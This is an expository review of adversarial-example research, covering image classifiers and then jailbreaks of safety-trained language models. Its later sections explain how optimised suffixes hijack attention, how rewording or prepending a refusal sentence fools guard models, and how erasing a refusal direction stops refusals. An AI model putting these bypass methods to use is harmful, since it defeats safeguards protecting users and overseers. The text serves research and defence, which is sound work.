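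To show that such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the next class in the list, then gave it that class's label, so a picture of a cat was labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If it had learned only what people can see, it would have called cats deer and got nearly everything wrong. Instead it got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real deer.

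When the researchers chose the target classes at random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%. That result is harder to interpret because the perturbations can then also contain traces of visible features. In the first version, the visible features all point to the wrong class.

### Attacks without a useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the outcome depends on how one searches for the perturbation. The search minimised

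L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class)

The first term pushes the attacked classifier f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps ten other classifiers f_i, trained on the same task, on the right one. The attack still succeeded on f 98.6% of the time, but it transferred to a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment. A classifier trained on the non-transferable pictures got 2.5% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on pictures from an ordinary attack.

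In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They took the new result as further evidence that transfer and useful features are linked.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data had no fragile pattern to exploit. Each picture was black or white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures had the wrong label. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule can withstand changes of 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples failed on almost every test picture when the pixels changed by 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

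### Measuring the mix

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, treat these as two separate weaknesses. They use the name "adversarial bug" for an attack that succeeds without adding or removing predictive patterns in the data, and they propose a way to tell for each picture which weakness the attack used. They train four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting weights and average the copies' output probabilities. Writing F for this average, the score is

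JS_Δ = JS(F(original), F(attacked)) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary pictures of the true class and ordinary pictures of the attacker's target class.

If the ensemble's answers for typical cat and deer pictures are 0.80 apart and an attack on a cat picture moves its answer by 0.04, the score is 0.05. The other copies' answers barely changed, so the attack probably exploited a weakness specific to one set of weights. If the ensemble's answer moves by 0.76, the score is 0.95. Replacing the cat picture with a deer picture would move the answer about as far, which suggests that the attack changed a pattern all the copies learned from the data. A high score shows only that the ensemble's answer moved, possibly to a third class. Crawford and colleagues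 expect a continuum between the two kinds of attack, and they warn that the method may fail where separately trained copies differ a lot.

The researchers checked the interpretation in two ways. First, they repeated the mislabelling experiment with non-transferable attack pictures, and the resulting classifiers did about as badly as guessing (7.8% and 11.3%). Second, they altered the attack pictures with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used to train the attacked model. A model trained this way should learn patterns that survive such changes. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attack pictures kept the attacker's label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferable ones did, and 85.7% reverted to the correct class. However, the researchers had constructed the non-transferable pictures so that they would not affect the ensemble, so low-scoring pictures from an ordinary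 attack may be less fragile.

The share of successful attacks that count as bugs depends on the size of the perturbation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at the loosest of the three thresholds, which counts a successful attack as a bug if its score is below 0.10.

| ε | Ordinary model: accuracy under attack (%) | Ordinary model: bugs among successful attacks (%) | Adversarially trained model: accuracy under attack (%) | Adversarially trained model: bugs among successful attacks (%) |
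|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Small perturbations often produce bugs, while larger ones mostly change data features. With adversarial training, this shift happens at much larger perturbations. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ordinary model's share of bugs also fell as the perturbation size ε grew, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

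The percentages for the adversarially trained model are shares of a smaller number of successful attacks, so they are easy to misread. At 5/255, attacks lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points and the ordinary model's by about 93. Bugs therefore affected roughly 4 in 100 test pictures for the adversarially trained model and 14 in 100 for the ordinary one, which fits the researchers' view that adversarial training also protects against bugs.

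The 0.2% at 8/255 describes what a particular attack did, and a different optimiser could find a different mix of bugs and data features in the same model. It does not show that the ordinary model had almost no bugs left. When Crawford and colleagues searched for non-transferable attacks at 16/255, they succeeded on 98.1% of pictures. A standard search with that large a perturbation limit changes data features because the gradient points towards them.

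### Neither kind amounts to thin data

An attack on a data feature often exploits something that is common in the training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of deer, and a faint pattern that identifies deer in new pictures must appear in many of them. More pictures of deer would contain it too. The word "share" in VLGuard's harmful questions is a similar case.

Bugs are no better a guide to missing data, because they don't correspond to any kind of natural picture a developer could collect. They can also become rarer without any change to the data. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the model's weights shift slightly. At 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to change data features stayed at about 3/255 on average, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

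This type of score also could not distinguish a coverage gap from an abundant shortcut. Language models that learned to refuse from the same data would probably share both weaknesses, so an attack on either one could affect every model in the ensemble and score near 1.

The choice of data still affects vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training picture so that it kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier, then trained a new classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under a small attack was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. The benefit faded against stronger attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a model had 2.0% accuracy at an attack size of 8/255, while an adversarially trained model had 61.6%. They found that the new model had learned fragile features again, and concluded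 that the features a model learns depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the data set.

### When there are too few examples overall

A shortage of data can also cause adversarial examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied pictures with d pixels in two classes. Each pixel's average value has opposite signs in the two classes, and random noise with a standard deviation of around d^(1/4) is added to it. One training example is enough to train an ordinary classifier with an error below 1%. They prove that, once ε exceeds a small threshold, about ε²√d examples are enough to train a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε per pixel, and that no learning algorithm can do this with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

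For example, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with an average value of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weights are the pixel values of a single training picture, multiplied by that picture's label. To score a new picture, the classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The sign of the score gives the class. The individual weights are mostly noise, but over 10,000 pixels the noise nearly cancels. The score averages 10,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

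An attacker makes the noise in the weights add up instead of canceling. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, and around half of the pictures end up in the wrong class. Averaging 100 training pictures reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,500, and the classifier still works.

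Ilyas and colleagues see no conflict with their own account. Robust training discards fragile features, so each example provides less usable information and the model needs more examples.

Real pictures show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially until it fitted the training set even under attack. Its accuracy on test pictures was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

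The gap between the number of examples needed for robust and ordinary learning depends on the data and the model. If every pixel is either −1 or +1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the number of examples they needed on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. This is compatible with the gap that Schmidt and colleagues found, because their gap occurs in a case where ordinary learning is very easy, while the worst case is already hard for ordinary learning.

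The extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and instability, which means that changing the input changes the prediction. Instability can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

More training data is only a limited remedy for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) concluded from 238 CIFAR-10 training runs that further progress will require better algorithms and architectures. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model and data size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

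This shortage differs from a coverage gap because no kind of picture is missing in the example with 10,000 pixels. More random samples from the same source solve the problem. The attack shows that the estimated weights are noisy everywhere, which doesn't help identify what data to collect.

### Transfer as a screening test

Testing whether attacks transfer between separately trained models can at least screen out weaknesses that belong to one model. If an attack works on one copy but fails on others trained on the same data in the same way, developers have little reason to write new examples in response. The mislabelling experiments support this use, since new classifiers learned almost nothing useful from non-transferable attacks. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on their mislabelled pictures. The better an architecture did on ordinary test pictures, the more often attacks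 transferred to normally trained models of that architecture.

Passing the screen is weaker evidence, because models can share a weakness for several reasons, including having learned from the same limited sample. In the problem Schmidt and colleagues analysed, a single perturbation calculated from the training examples defeats every learning algorithm that uses those examples. Training the copies on separate samples would help detect weaknesses that come from a shared sample.

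Attacks may also transfer because models arrange what they learn in similar ways. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that attacks can exploit this overlap. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network arranged its features differently, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network. Such attacks can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces, so a transferable attack need not contain a pattern that is useful in itself. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that overlap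 may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but note that researchers have not reached a consensus.

The training method also affects which attacks work on a model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on labels with models trained in three ways that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. A weakness shared by several models may therefore come from what they were trained to do, and adding data would not necessarily remove it.

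### From pixels to text

The distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts for language models uses the same idea of transfer, but the numbers from image experiments don't apply to text. A small perturbation leaves a cat recognisable as a cat, so the correct label stays the same. An adversarial suffix adds whole tokens, and a rewording can change what the user is asking for. Text also has no natural equivalent of ε, because adding ten tokens is not ten times as large a change as adding one. A developer therefore can't use the perturbation size at which image attacks shift from bugs to data features as a threshold for suffixes, or use the √d result to work out how many refusals to write.

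The test with flips and crops is also hard to repeat on language models. It worked because the image classifier had learned to ignore those changes. Changing a few characters in a suffix may break it just because the tokens are different, whether or not the weakness behind it is shared. Transfer tests have a similar problem because language models often split the same text into different tokens, whereas image classifiers can all receive the same pixels. A suffix can therefore fail on a second model that has the same weakness.

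The largest difference is that a chat model learns from both pretraining text and safety data, while the classifiers in these experiments learned everything from one labelled training set. A pattern that a suffix exploits may be common in the pretraining text but absent from the safety data, and models from different companies share much of their pretraining text.

To isolate the effect of the safety data, researchers could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model with and without a certain kind of refusal example, then test whether attacks transfer between them. If an attack worked only on the copies without those examples, the missing data would be a likely cause. If it worked on all of them, the cause would more likely be something the copies share, such as pretraining or the training method.

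## Comparing adversarial trigger words with the training data

An attack that transfers between models reveals a weakness they share, but not which training examples caused it. One way to look for the cause is to count how often the attack's words occur in the training data, and with which labels. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues did this for the much smaller language models of the time. They used gradients to search for universal triggers, short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to almost any input. Such a string cannot depend on the details of one input, so it is more likely to reflect something general in the model or its data.

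### One added word

The clearest result came from SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is about some students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" is an entailment.

Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence of each pair. They chose the word using the averaged gradients of two models and kept a third model for testing. Adding "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.15% or less on the first two models, and from 90.9% to 0.5% on the third. One model labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions.

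A human reader might also hesitate over a sentence that begins with "nobody", because it is a negation. "Championship" is not a negation, but it still cut accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1% on all three models, mostly by making them answer "neutral".

The likely cause is that crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and a quick way to contradict a description of a street scene is to write that nobody is there. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had already found that about two thirds of SNLI can be classified correctly from such habits. Researchers use the term dataset artifacts for these shortcuts, which come from how people collected or wrote the data.

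### Pointwise mutual information

To compare the triggers with the data, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI's second sentences by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the share of sentences that contain the word and have the label. PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

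Suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences are contradictions, and 20 of the 1,000 contain "nobody", of which 18 are contradictions. Then the PMI between "nobody" and contradiction is log₂(0.018 / (0.02 × 0.3)) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. This means "nobody" occurs with contradictions three times as often as it would by chance.

The ten trigger words listed for contradiction all ranked in the top 3% of the vocabulary by PMI with that label, with "nobody" first. Eight of the ten words for neutral were in the top 2%. For entailment, five of the ten fell below the 85th percentile, but attacks towards entailment mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap.

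They also worked in reverse, taking words with high PMI for contradiction straight from the training data and testing them as triggers. Three of these words cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, nearly as low as the gradient search had. This is strong evidence that the weakness came from the data. It also means the gradients were not needed to find it, since anyone with the training set could have counted words and tested those most skewed toward one label.

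In the example with 1,000 sentences, the word "nobody" appears often enough, but only two of the sentences containing it are not contradictions. Adding about 43 more non-contradictions with "nobody" would bring the PMI down to zero, while adding more contradictions with it would strengthen the shortcut.

More data from the same writers would not remove their bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models this bias as a probability r of discarding an example in which a word appears with the unexpected label. If the two labels are equally common, the word then appears with its expected label in 1/(2 − r) of cases. If r is 0.5, that share is two thirds, regardless of the data set's size.

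PMI has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores how much evidence there is. A word that occurs once in the 1,000 sentences, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.74 and outranks "nobody". Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to every count. Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. In the example, z is about 5.9 for "nobody" and 1.5 for the word that occurs once. The test also picks out very common words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "to" and "for", which are associated with neutral in SNLI. When the researchers gave a trained model single words as input, its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most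 associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. They caution that single words are unnatural inputs.

### A reading test that word counts explain less well

SQuAD is a reading test in which a model picks out the part of a paragraph that answers a question. Wallace and colleagues began each paragraph with a string containing a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions. They compared three versions of the string: the false answer alone, the false answer surrounded by words that often appear near correct answers to that type of question, and the false answer surrounded by words found by the gradient search. The table shows how often the attacked model gave the false answer.

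| Question type | False answer alone (%) | With high-PMI words (%) | With words from the gradient search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

Except on "who" questions, the high-PMI words added almost nothing. Some of the trigger words matched the data. For example, "because" had the highest PMI of any word before answers to "why" questions. Other trigger words never occurred near a true answer to the relevant type of question.

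The comparison slightly favoured the gradient search, though, because it could optimise the order of the words, while the high-PMI strings were the best of 20 random combinations. For "why" questions, shuffling the trigger's words reduced its success from 31.6% to 1.7% on average. Associations that involve word order could therefore still come from the data, and counting single words would miss them.

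Wallace and colleagues found another shortcut. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% for "why". The model evidently chose an answer that looked like a person, a date or a place without using the rest of the question. This pattern is between the question and the answer, so it does not appear in a ranking of neighbouring words.

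Part of each trigger also seems to have been specific to the model it was built for. Removing any word made the trigger less effective on that model, but removing the right words made it more effective on a second one, where effectiveness rose from 49.7% to 72.9% for the "why" trigger and from 30.7% to 51.3% for the "where" trigger. The researchers chose which words to remove by testing on the second model, which will have exaggerated the gain. Even so, anyone who treated every word of the original trigger as a clue to the training data would have included words that mattered only to the first model.

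The paper's third case is the closest to today's adversarial suffixes. A meaningless six-token string made GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. A version three times as large did so in 58 of 100. Wallace and colleagues did not compare this string with GPT-2's training data, so the paper does not show whether the good match on SNLI extends to free-form text.

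### Writing the missing counterexamples

If counterexamples are scarce, people can write them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used a method called counterfactual augmentation, paying crowd workers to edit existing examples to change the label and as little else as possible. For example, a worker might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one without changing the genre. The word "horror", which a simple classifier had used as a sign of a negative review, then appears equally often with both labels and no longer indicates either one.

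For SNLI, the workers edited either the first or second sentence. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a then widely used language model, after training on three data sets.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on pairs with an edited first sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 |
| 8,300, of which 6,600 edited | 73.5 | 64.6 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 |

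Using 60 times as many ordinary pairs raised accuracy on the edited pairs by about 10 percentage points. Replacing most of the small training set with edited pairs raised it by 20 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 4. After training on the mixed set, a separate model that saw only the second sentence got 44.0% of the original pairs right, down from 60.2%, as expected if the edits had weakened the artifacts.

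These gains may overstate the benefit because crowd workers edited the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. Results on data from other sources are mixed. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT trained with edited film reviews did better than BERT trained with the same number of original ones on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no such benefit for SNLI, and the edited data sometimes made models less robust to challenging examples.

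*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests why. Writers who make minimal edits often change only one of several things that properly determine the label. Suppose a review is negative because of both its adjectives and its star rating, and the writers change only the adjectives. The rating then appears with both labels, and the model learns to ignore a useful signal. Freer edits may avoid this. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used machine-written edits that could differ more from the original. Models trained on them beat models trained on crowd workers' edits on most film-review tests with outside data, but did worse on test reviews that people had edited.

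Always changing the label can also leave words associated with labels. If writers make every negative review positive by replacing "terrible" with "great", both words stay as closely tied to their labels as before. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, edits remove a word's association with a label if they change the label about half the time. They checked this on a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where the label changed in 43% of cases for the typical word, and almost all the associations disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit changed the label, the associations looked the same as in the original reviews.

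### The same comparison for refusals

For safety data, the two labels would be "refuse" and "answer". Researchers would attack a model whose safety data is public, check whether the words in successful attacks are associated with the "answer" label in that data, and then try attacks using words chosen from the data alone. Testing the same words on a copy of the model without safety fine-tuning would show which ones work because of pretraining. No study appears to have made this whole comparison for a safety-trained language model, but several have done parts of it.

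An optimised suffix may contain tokens that never occur in the safety data. PMI is undefined for these tokens. Adding 100 to every count makes their PMI zero if the labels are equally common, the same as for an ordinary word unrelated to the label. PMI therefore tests for shortcuts, while finding missing tokens requires plain counts. Even a count of zero does not show that the token's absence caused the failure.

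Chen and colleagues came closest to this comparison with VLGuard, an image-and-text dataset in which harmless questions usually begin with "what". They found this word from word counts, without using gradients. Against a model trained on VLGuard, with three tries each, a 20-token optimised suffix succeeded on only 5.5% of harmful questions, about a tenth as often as rewording them to start with "what". However, they had optimised the suffix on the model before safety fine-tuning, using a single harmful request, so it had little chance to exploit weaknesses that the fine-tuning introduced. They also found that masking "what" in harmful questions made the model more likely to refuse, and masking "share" in harmless ones made it less likely to, as the word counts would predict.

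Counts also match failures well for guard models, which are separate classifiers that check whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two training sets for such models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". The researchers then added a stock refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged.

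| Guard model | Training data | Harmful responses newly passed as unharmful (%) | Same, with an unrelated sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Each figure counts a response if any of three inserted sentences changed the verdict. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that included explanations and offers of other help as well as refusals, so a refusal was no longer the main sign of a safe response. The models also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the data.

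In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and measured how far each word moved a chat model's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. On held-out prompts, words from the top 1% raised one model's refusal rate by 37 percentage points, and words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 17. The rankings from eight models agreed only in part, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.81, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. The researchers did not compare the rankings with any safety data. A follow-up study could use a public data set to check whether those 60 words are also the ones most closely tied to refusals.

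Single words probably matter less for refusals than they did for SNLI. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted prompts into four groups of 120, according to whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. In a logistic regression, actual harm multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 170 (weight 5.12) and alarming language by about 9 (weight 2.20). The groups came from different public collections, so other differences in style may have contributed to these results.

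Harmful requests in common test sets are mostly worded in alarming language. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that openly criminal phrases dominate AdvBench and HarmBench, and that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates. A model could score well on such prompts without learning much about harmful requests worded in ordinary language.

Word counts in the prompts also don't capture the effect of the responses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on the same 256 harmful prompts with different replies. After training on replies with a stock refusal and an explanation, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 71% after training on the explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Every word in the prompts had the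 same PMI in both cases, but the model relied on alarming words to very different degrees.

Xue and colleagues tried a form of counterfactual augmentation on refusal data by adding harmless rewrites of their harmful training requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. With 248 of these rewrites, a Llama 3 model refused 21% of ordinary user requests, compared with 57% when the harmless data was about 22,000 general examples. The share of harmful prompts that it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set. All the edits turned harmful requests into harmless ones. Resisting attacks also calls for edits that make harmless requests harmful while keeping the wording that usually gets an answer.

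## Where optimised suffixes act inside safety-trained models

Researchers can trace what a suffix does inside the model by blocking or replacing parts of the computation and checking whether the model refuses again. This helps when the suffix consists of tokens that never occur in the safety data, because word counts are then of little use.

A language model processes text in layers. Each token has an activation, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Information passes from one token to a later one only through attention, which computes vectors from the earlier tokens and adds a weighted sum of them to the later token's activation. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

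A chat model's prompt also contains template tokens, fixed markers that the software puts around the user's message. The last few come between the message and the answer. They are the same for every request, so any information about the request at those positions came through attention.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

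r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

If the two means were (4, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (3, 0), and the first number would separate the two groups. The researchers calculated r for every layer and every template position after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusals. Erasing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

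In Qwen 1.8B, the refusal direction is normally strong at the last token before the answer to a harmful instruction. Appending one optimised suffix to 128 harmful instructions made the direction about as weak at that token as it was for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction usually attended to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they attended mainly to the suffix.

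Arditi and colleagues call this analysis limited because it covers only one suffix and one small model. They also note that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Their control is still useful for the diagnostic, because random suffixes of the same length also put strange text after a harmful request but left the refusal direction strong. A lack of training examples that refuse requests ending in gibberish therefore doesn't explain why the optimised suffix worked.

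### The tokens just before the answer

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG, the best-known gradient-based suffix optimiser, to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They optimised each suffix on one harmful instruction, then tested the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

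To find which tokens the suffixes act through, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of tokens at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention from the suffix to the final template tokens. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, only occasionally made an attack fail.

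The researchers tested whether suffixes work only by producing an agreeable opening to the answer. They wrote that opening in themselves and blocked the suffix's route to the template tokens. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, which suggests that the suffixes do more than produce the opening.

They also tried the reverse, using activation replacement on 300 pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair used the same harmful instruction, but one had failed and the other had succeeded. Copying the attention outputs at the final template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed, even though their prompts still contained the ineffective suffix. Extending the replacement to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly further, which fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly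 affects the start of a response.

A high saliency score on a template token doesn't suggest any wording to add to the safety data. Harmful and harmless prompts contain the same template, and its tokens matter because the model combines information from the request and the suffix at those positions.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. In a given layer, the attention output there is a vector Y, the sum of the contributions from all the tokens so far. If Y_T is the part that comes from a stretch of text T, its dominance score is

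D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the harmful instruction (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 0). Their sum Y is then (4, 2), and ‖Y‖² is 20. The suffix scores (3×4 + 1×2)/20 = 0.7, the instruction 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, but a part of the prompt has a negative score if its contribution has a negative dot product with Y.

The researchers compared 100 optimised suffixes on 30 harmful instructions with other kinds of added text, including random words, unrelated facts, formatting requests and a handwritten jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any of these. In some layers they accounted for almost all of it, while the harmful instruction's contribution fell to almost nothing.

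Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55, which was among the strongest but still leaves much of the variation unexplained. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of a harmful answer. The score measures how much a suffix contributes but not what it contributes, which Ben-Tov and colleagues leave to later work.

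The heads' attention weights on the suffix would be a simpler but less reliable measure. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that these weights depend on where the added text appears in the prompt.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that needs no training and no information about where a suffix begins. The defence finds the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the final template tokens that have the highest attention weights, and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts and measured general usefulness with AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

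| Model | Attack success without defence (%) | Attack success with defence (%) | Change in AlpacaEval (points) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The defence more than halved attack success on all three models without any new training examples. However, the optimiser built these suffixes without the defence in place, so the test does not show how well the defence would work against suffixes designed to get around it.

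### Heads that attacks suppress

Some components that respond to harmful requests stay active even when an attack succeeds. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B with both optimised suffixes and jailbreaks written in ordinary language. From about 10,000 attack prompts, the study kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, leaving 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. It then measured how much each attention head's output contributed to the refusal direction.

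Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama 3, 21 responded to harmful requests, but much less under attack. Most of these were in the first four layers. Another 17, mainly in the middle layers, became more active under attack, and 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well with or without an attack.

To test whether the suppressed heads mattered, Yin and colleagues reduced how much eight of them contributed to the refusal direction on plain harmful requests. Llama 3 then answered 95% of the requests it had previously refused. When they did the same to 21 randomly chosen heads, it answered only 4%. Suppressing a few heads is enough to stop most refusals, though they don't claim that every real attack works this way.

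*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that refusals depended on a small share of the heads. In Llama 2, jailbreaks reduced the combined contribution of the eight most important heads to the refusal direction, but different attacks weakened different heads. A list of the heads weakened by one attack may therefore miss heads that another attack would weaken.

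Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety features without erasing them. Their evidence comes from a detector that reads the model's internal activations and needs no training. They scored it on ten test sets using F1, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On Llama 3 the detector averaged 0.888, compared with 0.797 for using the model's own refusals as the detector and 0.880 for the guard model WildGuard. On Llama 2 it averaged 0.752.

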